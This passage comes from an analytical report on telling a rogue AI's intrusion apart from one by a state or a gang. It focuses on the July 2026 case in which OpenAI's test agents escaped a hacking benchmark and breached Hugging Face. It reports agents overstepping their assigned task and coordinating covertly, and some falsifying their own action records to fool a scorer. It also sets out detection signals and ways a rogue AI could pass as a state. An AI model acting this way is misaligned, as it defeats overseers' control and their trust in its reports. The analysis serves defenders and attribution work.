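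Google also reported the first case it had seen of attackers automating the discovery and use of software flaws without a human in the loop. On an exposed server, it found a system of AI agents that studied software updates to work out what they fixed, then wrote and launched attacks. A person had built the system and given it access to AI models, so it was still human-directed AI. The settings file contained comments in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The comments, like a Cyrillic keyboard, are as consistent with a criminal gang as with the Russian state, though a French official might take the activity for the state's.

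The North Korean case in Google's report suggests that a state's intrusion could also be mistaken for a rogue AI's. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes how a suspected North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, targeted cryptocurrency platforms in the United States and Europe. The hackers altered settings so that the victims' copies of Claude Code downloaded a back door on startup. They also named some of their access keys after Microsoft's Copilot assistant to hide their movements. A victim who looked no further might think that an AI assistant had malfunctioned, and investigators who accept that rogue AIs exist can wrongly blame one for a state's attack.

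Google's analysts think current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, also find that agents using standard tools left distinct operational traces. Such traces suggest that an AI was involved but don't identify its operator. Google expects future tools to be stealthier, so defenders may not have this advantage for long.

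### If an operator loses control

In all these cases, someone set the agent to attack. An operator could also lose control of an agent that pursues its task in an unintended way, or that an outsider has tampered with. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* notes that OpenAI's experimental agents left their testing environment and got into the AI platform Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. States and gangs have strong reasons to deploy hacking agents, so some future rogue AIs may start out as their tools. Such an agent might keep using its former operator's servers and methods, so even a close match with a state's earlier intrusions wouldn't prove that the state had ordered a new one.

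An agent that nobody controls also has to keep itself running. It needs computing power and perhaps money, and it has to avoid being shut down. Early rogue AIs would probably find this difficult. When a person directs the AI, that person can rent the servers, and investigators can look for the customer. But a state that worries about attribution has a reason to let its agent arrange its own servers, which would remove one of the more useful differences between a state's agent and a rogue AI.

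### What machine speed no longer shows

Before AI agents, an analyst who saw skilled intrusions at many organisations in the same fortnight could reasonably infer that the attacker had a large staff, which made a state or a major gang more likely. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on large cyber operations, and that AI agents will ease it. The Cairn campaign against 19 organisations suggests that agents have already eased this shortage, at least for attacks that rely on familiar weaknesses.

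Speed doesn't reveal how skilled the operator is either. In November 2026 the FBI warned that people with minimal technical expertise could use ARTEX, another open-source attack framework, to run complex operations against several targets at once, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a criminal who used AI agents to do work that would normally take human operators about two weeks. The agents used more than 50 of the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intrusion methods maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. The victim knew that the attacker wanted money because there was a ransom negotiation, in which the attacker also admitted to using AI. Before any ransom demand arrived, the range of techniques could easily have suggested a state.

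Speed also doesn't show that nobody was in charge. GTG-1002's operators needed only a few minutes to approve hours of work, and the Zhuhai operator may have given a single instruction. A rogue AI and a state's AI could both send several commands a second, so that speed is about as likely to come from either. If the ministry's technicians establish that their intruder was an AI agent, they have hardly any reason to doubt that the neighbour sent it, though they do have reason to doubt that an officer was typing at three in the morning.

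## What did the AI intrusions of 2026 look like to their victims, and whom did they suspect?

The best-documented intrusion by a rogue AI happened at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, AI agents that the developer OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had told them to hack the targets in its test, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and learned only on 20 July that OpenAI's models were probably responsible. Until then, much like the ministry, it knew that the intruder was skilled but could not identify it.

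### What Hugging Face saw

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, and one of the company's computers ran the intruder's commands while processing it. Over a weekend the intruder took control of that machine, collected passwords and access keys, and moved into several clusters of servers. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

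On 13 July they also changed a private code repository and opened a draft proposal to alter the company's code, which nobody merged. Other organisations build on what they download from Hugging Face, so its staff had good reason to worry that someone was trying to tamper with the software it distributes. The staff checked the company's published software and found it clean.

Hugging Face published a forensic timeline on 27 July, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruding agents' actions, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. About 4,900 of them took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got into the company's servers, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with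 7,677.

Most of these actions achieved nothing. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted by the user skybrian on the discussion site Tildes, gives longer extracts from the timeline. They describe an intruder that tried many routes, switched when blocked, and kept returning to earlier leads. It worked from temporary computing environments that each started from scratch, and rebuilt its tools every time. The route that finally worked was hard to find among thousands of failures.

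In its first announcement, Hugging Face wrote that it had separated the real damage from "decoy activity". Calling activity a decoy implies that the intruder meant to mislead. A simpler explanation for at least some of it is that hundreds of agents were trying different things at once and mostly failing. An analyst who mistakes these failures for decoys will think the intruder more cunning than it was. The agents did hide some of their work, though. They encrypted many of their commands, and they encrypted one stolen archive and split it into five parts before uploading it.

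The agents don't seem to have rented any servers that investigators could have recognized. They worked largely from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet. They also used public websites and other people's accounts, whose passwords they had found online, and left instructions for the hijacked machines in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. An investigator who traced the traffic back would have reached Modal's customer, who was no more responsible than the woman in Arkansas in Lin's example.

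Hugging Face found only five datasets in which the intruder had opened customer content. They were apparently connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two collections of hacking tests for AI models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. This is decent evidence that the intruder wasn't a thief, but much weaker evidence that it wasn't an intelligence service, which might well want hacking exercises and their solutions to train its own AI agents.

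The intruder also did little damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the forensic timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously. That description also roughly fits Volt Typhoon's operators, and American agencies concluded that they were preparing for a war.

On the other hand, the intrusion was short. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, so the company must have noticed it almost at once. Spies usually go unnoticed for far longer. A spy who wanted to stay in the network would presumably have attempted fewer than 17,600 actions. This is only modest evidence against a state, though, because the agents that Amazon linked to China were just as noisy.

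The methods revealed very little. Hugging Face wrote that a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security practitioners, likewise says that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not. The company therefore had strong evidence that a machine had carried out the intrusion, but hardly any about who, if anyone, had sent it.

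### What Hugging Face concluded

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from beginning to end. The company thought the system was built on software for security research. It did not know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or an open-weight model without restrictions. Hugging Face named no state, gang or person, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

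So the company correctly made the first of the three findings, that an AI did the work, within days. It had some help that the ministry might not get. Its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through alerts, detected the intrusion, but the 17,600 actions in the forensic timeline come from logs on an outside computer that the agent had hijacked. Hugging Face obtained some of those logs while it was stopping the intrusion and matched them with its own records. The "attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events that it was already analyzing by 16 July is probably the same material. This access made Hugging Face more like Unit 42 or Amazon, which read the attackers' exposed servers, than like an ordinary victim with only its own logs. As an AI company, it also had staff who knew what an agent's work looks like.

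Hugging Face had not made the second finding, that no one directed the attack. On 20 July its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that his team had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". He evidently imagined human approvals like those in the GTG-1002 campaign. Forlini writes that, according to Hugging Face's analysis, no human had initiated the attack or directed its progress, but Delangue's own words are the better guide to what he believed.

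The word "autonomous" probably caused some of this confusion. People use it both for an agent that nobody is steering, such as the one in Zhuhai after its first instruction, and for an agent that nobody sent. Hugging Face had good evidence that nobody was steering the agent, but no evidence that it had acted without being sent.

Delangue's assumption was reasonable at the time. Earlier that month the security company Sysdig had described what it considered the first fully autonomous ransomware attack. The hacking agents that defenders had heard about mostly belonged to attackers, so a defender who found a new one would naturally look for the attacker behind it.

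The third finding was which system had done it, and both of Hugging Face's suggestions were wrong. Nobody had tricked the model, and it wasn't open-weight. OpenAI had switched off some of its own models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. The security-research software Hugging Face noticed was a real clue, but spies and thieves use that kind of software too, as the Cairn cases show. Hugging Face didn't include a developer's own test among the possibilities it published, but unlike the ministry's imaginary team, it went no further than "not known".

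### How the two companies found the connection

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Detects an intruder and removes it | Apparently doesn't know that its agents are attacking another company |
| 16 July | Announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin | |
| 17 July | | As a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
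| 19 July | | Gets an alert about its own network and traces it to a hacking test |
| 20 July | Recognises credentials that its intruder had stolen | Finds those credentials among its agents' files and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | Says publicly that it believes OpenAI meant no harm | Admits publicly that its models were responsible |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts OpenAI's first contact on 16 July instead, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Either way, OpenAI, whose agents had broken in, was asking Hugging Face whether OpenAI had been harmed too. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI apparently did not know about the attack on an outside company until Hugging Face disclosed it. If police had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models were responsible, it would probably have sincerely said no.

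A sincere denial is therefore weak evidence if the person making it doesn't know what their agents are doing. Suppose the ministry's neighbour tests hacking agents in a secret laboratory. Its foreign minister could deny the intrusion in good faith, and even intercepted calls between puzzled officials would show only that those officials hadn't ordered it or hadn't heard about it.

OpenAI had received several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside its research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, an internal store from which agents were supposed to download software packages. They took that copy of the store offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI knew that its agents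 had broken into its own systems but didn't realise that they had moved on to someone else's. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Even the alert of 19 July was about a different attack, in which agents were breaking further into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI says this attack did not contribute to the intrusion at Hugging Face. While cleaning up, the responders looked through files from an account the agents had been using to store their material at an outside service, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after it was broken into.

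That match alone would not have proved much, since stolen credentials circulate and two intruders can easily have the same ones. But Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory store. An unrelated intruder would be unlikely to have left traces of both.

So by 20 July, Hugging Face's own evidence contained a clue to the third finding. OpenAI's account of the exchange does not make clear when Hugging Face first noticed the name or how it interpreted it. On its own, the name could have meant that OpenAI was another victim or the intruder's next target, or that someone had planted it. It became good evidence of the attack's origin only when someone at OpenAI could compare it with what the agents had been doing.

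The two companies were lucky. Hugging Face had published an announcement, the agents had caused enough trouble at OpenAI to set off an alarm, and OpenAI had kept the files. OpenAI also had no reason to hesitate before contacting Hugging Face, since it was a customer of theirs in the same country and wanted help with what looked like a separate problem. Two governments in a border dispute would be much less likely to compare stolen passwords.

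Hugging Face also accepted OpenAI's explanation quickly. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that on 21 July, the day of the public admission, Delangue said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". No independent reviewer had yet seen the agents' records. He had little reason to doubt the admission, because a company gains nothing by falsely confessing that it hacked a partner. But a government caught spying would gain a good deal by saying that its AI did it by accident, so the minister can't trust the neighbour's confession as Delangue trusted OpenAI's, even if the wording is identical.

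### What the agents were after

Both companies first explained the attack as an attempt to cheat on a test by stealing the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, August 2026) later found a stranger motive. For that report, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and written reasoning.

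Each task in ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program through a known flaw and bring back a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw couldn't be used to break in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some of them noticed traces of other agents in the software store and began leaving each other messages there. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but between 8 and 13 July roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

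Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal it. But they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators conclude that the attack seemed mainly an effort to understand how the scorer worked, more than to obtain answer keys. As far as they know, OpenAI had never built such a check.

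Hugging Face could not have learned this from the 17,600 actions, because an agent looking for the answers would open much the same datasets as one looking for the marking scheme. Wijk and colleagues could tell the difference because they had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote to themselves. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They are still better placed to judge the motive than either company was in July.

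Investigators attributing an intrusion ordinarily ask who would benefit. In this case, some programs were trying to pass a test and acting on a mistaken assumption about how OpenAI would mark it. An official at the ministry would be unlikely to think of this, and would find the border dispute a much more natural motive.

The agents' cooperation could also have misled an outsider. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of the total on the message board during its active periods. Others passed the work on and developed signals for claiming a task or telling another agent to stop. Hugging Face mostly described one "agent" or a swarm of temporary machines, and did not see how the agents were organised. A victim that noticed many intruders dividing up the work and sharing stolen keys would reasonably suspect an office with managers and staff.

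The timing could also mislead. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and experienced hackers like weekends because fewer defenders are at work. But activity peaked that day at least partly because OpenAI had launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. Many of the agents' runs then ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face's count of actions fell by about half that day and fell again the next. The company was fighting the intruder at the time, which probably explains part of the drop. An analyst who knew nothing about the test might have concluded that a disciplined team had struck at the weekend and withdrawn once the victim noticed.

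Agents joined the attack although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. This later evidence doesn't support the suggestion in Fortune's July article that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The intrusion was an accident in the sense that OpenAI didn't intend it, but the agents went after Hugging Face deliberately.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the investigators also found small falsifications, where an agent had altered its own record to make it look as if it had run a different command. The agents did this to deceive the scorer rather than the police, but a suspicious government would want to know about it before accepting such transcripts as proof that nobody gave an order.

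### The other organisations the agents reached

In an update to its public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that during the Hugging Face incident its agents had also used exposed passwords to get into four accounts on four other services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read from the other two. OpenAI said they had got into a few more accounts the same way during other tests.

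OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of the services directly, so it was at least one of their sources for what had happened. It is unclear whether any of them had noticed anything or suspected anyone. The agents logged in to two of the accounts with valid credentials and only read them, so the owners of those accounts would have had very little to notice. Modal said its platform was not compromised, although the agents had taken over a customer's application.

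The agents had also accessed Hugging Face before the July intrusion. On 13 May one of them used someone's exposed access token to search the site for a missing file. On 26 May others found six tokens and used them to create a repository, and one of these agents then set up a small relay for web traffic on the site. OpenAI has no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July intrusion, and says the activity came from unrelated work.

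Agents with different tasks went to the same website because it is an obvious place to look for material from AI tests. If Hugging Face's investigators had found those visits in July, they could easily have mistaken them for preparation. The intruder would have appeared to collect access tokens in May, test a relay and return in force two months later, as analysts expect a patient state group to do. Repeated visits to one victim are normally good evidence of a plan, but they are weaker evidence when many agents with similar training may independently decide that the victim has what they need.

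Shared code and keys on OpenAI's own network are another example of an unreliable clue. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model came across keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Such overlap ordinarily suggests that the same people carried out both intrusions. An outside analyst who attributed both to a single operator would have named the right company, but the two sets of agents had separate tasks and ran on separate models.

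OpenAI still found it easier than Hugging Face did to work out where its intruders came from, because its staff knew which tests were running and could connect the June and July alerts with ExploitGym. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions to study and did not know there was a test.

### Did anyone blame a state?

No one is known to have publicly accused a state between 16 and 21 July. Hugging Face's announcement doesn't name one, and neither does Forlini's article of 20 July. The same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the case as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking. Police or intelligence officers may have had suspicions that week, but they don't seem to have made any public.

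People were talking about China that week because a Chinese model had helped the defenders. Hugging Face had first tried to analyze the logs with American commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, cited this as a reason not to limit American models. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) treats the episode as one in which an American model attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped defend it.

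Americans who worried about China could have blamed it for an unexplained attack on an important American AI company, but nobody prominent seems to have accused Beijing. This is some evidence that people don't automatically blame a rival for an unfamiliar intrusion.

It isn't strong evidence. The public had only five days to form a wrong theory before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The FBI took about that long to name North Korea after the Bybit theft, but it could compare that theft with earlier ones. By the time the public heard of the intrusion, Hugging Face had also contained the damage and could leave the police to work out who was responsible. The intrusion also didn't happen during a military crisis, when officials who expect an attack from a particular country may need much less evidence to believe one has happened.

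Schneier, a security expert, asks readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and writes, "This would be an international crisis." This is his conjecture, and he doesn't explain how the crisis would develop, but mistaken blame could cause one. Suppose the network name in Hugging Face's evidence had belonged to a Chinese laboratory. The technical trace would have been correct, and American investigators would have had a Chinese company, security-research software and an intruder interested in hacking exercises. They would also have known that companies such as i-Soon hack for the Chinese state. Many of them would have concluded that Beijing was behind the intrusion, and a truthful explanation about a badly designed test would have sounded like an excuse.

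Schneier also asks why prosecutors aren't charging OpenAI under the American computer crime law, and compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from its laboratory. So some people who accept that nobody ordered the intrusion still want to hold the company responsible. The minister might feel the same about the neighbour's government.

Hugging Face found out what had broken in because a developer was able to tell it. The agents responsible, and those that entered the other services, were running in OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI had kept records, could search them and was willing to admit what it found. If an AI were running on stolen computers with no operator, nobody would contact the victim about leaked passwords. Hugging Face would probably still be looking for an unknown model and its "initiating humans". A company can leave that question open once it has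 closed the hole and replaced its passwords. The minister would find that harder, since she has to decide how to treat the neighbour in the meantime.

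## Which features would set a rogue AI apart from a state or a gang?

If no developer tells the ministry's analysts what broke in, they may have little evidence beyond the intruder's behaviour: how fast it worked, how many systems it attacked, how long it kept going, what it targeted and whether it demanded anything. The intruder could have been the neighbour's officers working by hand, AI agents run by the neighbour or a gang, or a rogue AI acting on nobody's orders.

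Most of the features people suggest for setting a rogue AI apart from a state or a gang are better for distinguishing a machine from a person than one machine from another. The minister mainly needs to do the harder task of distinguishing the neighbour's AI agents from an AI that nobody sent.

### What the experts expected

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked how outsiders could detect an AI system that had escaped human control. They interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as network security, AI development and open-source investigation. The three interviews on behavioural signatures were with a cybersecurity professional, a cybersecurity researcher who specialises in threat modelling, and an AI safety researcher.

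Bollinger and colleagues express the problem as a probability, p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour a defender sees, π is the circumstances, and θ is the hidden properties of the AI system, such as its real goals. To tell a rogue AI from human-directed AI, an analyst would need the likelihood ratio, which is this probability for a rogue AI divided by the same probability for human-directed AI. The paper doesn't estimate these probabilities, and little good data exists. According to the cybersecurity professional, the teams that defend networks don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing this doesn't help them stop the attack.

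All three experts thought the best clues were output patterns, meaning how much the intruder does and whether that is proportionate to its task. They trusted timing least. They had mixed views about the intruder's decisions as clues. Single steps look much the same whoever is behind them, but a whole campaign might contain choices that no person would make.

These forecasts came from a very small panel. The paper appeared on 23 June 2026, about three weeks before Hugging Face announced its intrusion, and says nobody had yet confirmed a rogue attack by a fully autonomous AI. The safety researcher said this left him not fully equipped to judge the question. The July intrusion allows a partial check of the forecasts, but it was only one case, and the agents came from a developer's own hacking test.

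The experts also doubted that analysts could always distinguish between the two kinds of AI. A person may give an agent a broad task, and the agent may carry it out by methods nobody authorised. Suppose an official in the neighbouring country asks an agent for a summary of the ministry's position on the border, and the agent breaks in to get it. Nobody ordered an intrusion, but the agent would go straight to the border files, as a spy would.

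### Speed, scale and persistence

Officers working by hand mostly act at human speed, with short bursts when they run a script. Agents can carry out several actions a second, whether or not anyone sent them. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, a blog post about findings by the security company Sysdig, describes an attacker's agent that in May 2026 went from break-in to copying a database in under an hour. A supervised agent sometimes has to wait for approval, which is the one difference in tempo that might help. But AgentLair (2026), another blog, reports only four to six human decision points in the GTG-1002 campaign, and a victim could easily miss so few pauses.

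The cybersecurity professional pointed out that attackers and defenders have long competed over timing. Defenders learned to look for suspiciously regular activity, so attackers added random delays, and defenders then tried to recognise the algorithms behind them. The threat-modelling researcher expected a rogue AI to imitate human schedules by working in the daytime and pausing overnight. The safety researcher thought it might not need to disguise its timing, because an agent with no deadline could split a large job into ordinary steps and carry them out at an ordinary pace.

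The July intrusion supports their scepticism. Bollinger and colleagues list continuous operation as a possible sign of an autonomous AI, but the pace at Hugging Face was very uneven. According to noze, the intruder's actions fell from 3,779 on the Thursday to 1,135 on the Friday, before the Saturday peak. An analyst could have thought a human team was spending Friday planning its next move. The main activity of each day also followed an order that a competent human team might have used. The intruder set up its means of control on Thursday, looked around on Friday and spread through the network on Saturday. On Sunday it went after source code, and on Monday it copied data, secured its access and cleaned up.

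The number of victims doesn't do much to distinguish a rogue AI from a state or a gang either. *Bringing Access Back* (Raggi, Aprahamian et al., 2024) describes an intruder whom the security company Mandiant tracks as UNC5174 and believes to be a former member of Chinese activist groups. In February 2024, this intruder claimed to have broken into hundreds of organisations, mostly in the United States and Canada, through one flaw in a remote-support program. Mandiant confirmed several of these intrusions and judged with moderate confidence that the rest were real. A hacker with a good attack on popular software can therefore reach many victims without large numbers of staff or AI agents.

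If an AI carried out the intrusion, great scale may even be slight evidence that the AI has an operator. The tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests ran on computers that OpenAI paid for, whereas an AI with no operator would have to find its own. Several of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees doubted that models that run on consumer hardware reason well enough to be much of a threat. A huge AI intrusion therefore suggests that someone is paying for the computing power, perhaps a state, a large gang or a developer that doesn't realise where its agents have gone.

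Persistence can mean staying in a network or refusing to give up. State spies working by hand tend to stay quietly for months, whereas AI agents, including a state's, often make thousands of attempts in a few days. Which kind of persistence a rogue AI shows depends on its goal. One that has escaped from a test may work hard until its task or its run ends. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI called one of the models in the July tests a "highly-persistent internal model".

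Bollinger and colleagues also describe a power-seeking agent that escapes from its developer and gathers computing power, money and copies of itself. It would have good reason to collect passwords, keep a way back into each network and otherwise do very little. Volt Typhoon's operators did the same in the networks of American water and energy companies. So the more a rogue AI works to keep itself running, the more it may look like a state preparing for war.

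### What the intruder went for

States and gangs usually choose victims who have something they want, although their agents may add others. A rogue AI breaks into whatever systems its task or its need for resources leads it to, and Bollinger and colleagues describe the victims of their power-seeking agent as incidental. A rogue AI's targets might therefore look odd.

Several states would presumably like access to Hugging Face's systems, because much of the AI industry downloads models and data from it. Field Effect's *F5 breached by nation-state actor; BIG-IP source code and vulnerability data stolen* (2025) describes an attack on F5, another important technology supplier. The intruder had long-term access to F5's product development systems and took source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. Socura's *F5 Security Breach* (2025) reports an alleged link to a suspected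 Chinese espionage group. The intruder at Hugging Face downloaded private code and opened collections of hacking tests, so an analyst who remembered the F5 case could reasonably have suspected another state of stealing code and hacking knowledge.

Once they were inside, the agents looked mainly for material about the tests, which was odd when they could have looked for customers' data or unreleased models. Hugging Face knew this because it had recovered thousands of individual actions and worked out which datasets the intruder had opened. Without that analysis, it could have told the police only that a skilled intruder had stolen passwords from an important AI company.

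The same thing could happen at any organisation that holds both valuable secrets and dull material. If an AI agent broke into a national health portal to check a number for a statistics exercise, officials would think first of the patient records, which a foreign intelligence service might well want. They could learn only from detailed logs that the agent had opened a single table. They would have the same difficulty if an agent got into a government website to find an old form.

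Even an odd list of victims can have a human explanation. UNC5174 attacked universities, charities, businesses in Hong Kong, and American and British government organisations, and tried to sell access to some of its victims. An intelligence service would be unlikely to choose this mix of targets, but it makes sense for someone who breaks in wherever possible and looks for buyers afterwards.

### Why silence can make a state look guiltier

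Hugging Face's intruder apparently made no demands. That silence suggests the intruder was neither an extortionist, who would need something from the victim, nor an activist, who would want an audience. It does little to distinguish a spy from a rogue AI, because spies normally stay silent and most rogue AIs probably would too.

Silence can still make officials more suspicious of a state. Suppose that, before considering the silence, the ministry's analysts put the probability that the neighbour was responsible at 60%, a gang at 38% and a rogue AI at 2%. Suppose also that the neighbour or a rogue AI would certainly have said nothing by now, but that a gang would have had only a one-in-four chance of staying silent. Once the analysts account for the silence, the probabilities become 84% for the neighbour, 13% for a gang and just under 3% for a rogue AI. The neighbour is still thirty times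 as likely as a rogue AI, so it gains nearly all the probability that the gang lost.

The invented numbers make this look neater than it is, because a rogue AI might well send a message. If it needed money, it could demand a ransom, and its victim would naturally blame a gang. It might also get money without threatening anyone. In the scenario that Bollinger and colleagues imagine, the power-seeking agent earns cryptocurrency by reporting software flaws to companies that pay for such reports.

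Another clue on their list is the absence of trades on underground markets. Human criminals often buy and sell stolen passwords and tools there, sometimes before anyone has used them. The threat-modelling researcher suggested that a rogue AI could do the whole job itself and leave no such trail. That would help distinguish it from a gang that buys its access, but a well-staffed intelligence service may not use those markets either. A rogue AI may also depend on other people more than the researcher expected, since OpenAI's agents used passwords whose owners had left them exposed online.

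### Doing too much for too little

The cybersecurity professional thought an autonomous AI would give itself away by doing far more than its aim requires. Human attackers have limited time, energy and motivation, so they tend to do the minimum. To disguise a program, a person might scramble one function and rename a few variables, while an AI might scramble the whole program. He added that typically only a state-level attacker would be so thorough. This is a serious problem for the ministry, because the supposed sign of a rogue AI is one that analysts also associate with states.

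He was also comparing an AI with a person working by hand. AI agents that people send are overly thorough too, like the password-guessing agents that Amazon linked to China. Excessive thoroughness is therefore good evidence that an AI carried out an intrusion, but much weaker evidence that nobody sent the AI.

Lack of supervision might help set a rogue AI apart. A person who checks an agent's work can stop it from wasting two days on a hopeless approach. If the ministry's intruder spends days on foolish things that any supervisor would have noticed, it is fair to infer that nobody is watching it closely. But someone may still have started the agent and left it unattended.

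A capability–goal mismatch occurs when an intruder uses great technical skill to pursue an aim that seems trivial. The cybersecurity professional expected a rogue AI to operate at the top level of a scale from the research organisation RAND, which corresponds to the most capable states, while pursuing minor objectives. The safety researcher also thought that a very sophisticated attack on something with minimal defences would be suspicious.

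A rogue AI's motive can set it apart from a gang. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the main driver of the attack was a highly capable research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents broke into a company to learn how a test would be marked, although they could already produce the answers. A gang would have had little reason to put so much effort into finding this out.

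But analysts can only notice a mismatch if they know the goal, and the threat-modelling researcher told the interviewers that nobody can detect goals, only behaviour. The paper's test for output patterns is whether an AI has gone beyond its assigned task. An organisation can apply this test to an AI system it runs, because it knows the task it assigned. The ministry doesn't know its intruder's task, so it has to guess the aim from the intruder's behaviour and then judge whether that behaviour went beyond the aim. If the guess is wrong, the judgement will be unreliable too.

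In the timeline that Schneier quotes, even Hugging Face seems to have mistaken the agents' main aim, although it knew by then which test they had been taking. An analyst who didn't know about the test, and saw so much skill used for such a trivial apparent aim, might reasonably assume that she hadn't found the real one. State intrusions can also show a mismatch between skill and apparent aim, for example when a state tries out a new tool on an easy target or when a contractor breaks in first and looks for a customer later.

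### Closing the door behind them

Bollinger and colleagues suggest that a rogue AI that breaks into a computer would probably repair the flaw it used, to keep later intruders out. They say this has "no direct analogue in human threat behaviour" and rate it as the most valuable of a group of technical signatures they propose collecting. If human intruders almost never did this, a repaired flaw would be very strong evidence of a rogue AI.

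By January 2020, people were already locking other attackers out of devices they had broken into. *Vigilante Deploying Mitigation for Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability While Maintaining Backdoor* (Ballenthin and Madeley, 2020) describes an intruder that the security company FireEye found on network devices that month. The intruder removed other people's malicious software and installed a program, which FireEye named NOTROBIN, that kept deleting the files other attackers needed to break in the same way. On one device, NOTROBIN blocked more than a dozen attempts in three days. It also let in anyone who had a secret key, and FireEye recovered nearly 100 different keys from copies of the program.

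UNC5174 tried something similar in October 2023. After creating hidden accounts on an F5 device, the intruder ran the manufacturer's repair script. Raggi and colleagues think this was an attempt to keep unrelated attackers out. A device is worth more if nobody else controls it, especially to an intruder who wants to sell access, and a second, clumsier intruder may attract the administrator's attention. The intruder behind NOTROBIN first removed programs that mine cryptocurrency, and FireEye suggested that this was to avoid such attention. These programs are easy to spot because they use nearly all of a device's processing power.

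Rogue AIs might still repair security holes more often than people do, which would make a repaired hole some evidence of a rogue AI. Nobody knows how often either does it. In the only well-documented case of a rogue AI, at Hugging Face, the company closed the hole itself, so that case doesn't support the idea.

A repaired hole could easily increase suspicion of a state. FireEye didn't say whether the intruder behind NOTROBIN was a criminal or a state. It hadn't seen the intruder come back to use its access, and concluded that it might be quietly collecting access for a later campaign. Mandiant judged with moderate confidence that UNC5174 sold access to victims' systems, and saw signs that it was a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security. If a victim's technicians find a repaired hole and a silent intruder, they will have precedents for suspecting a contractor or a state preparing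 a later campaign.

### Recognising the software

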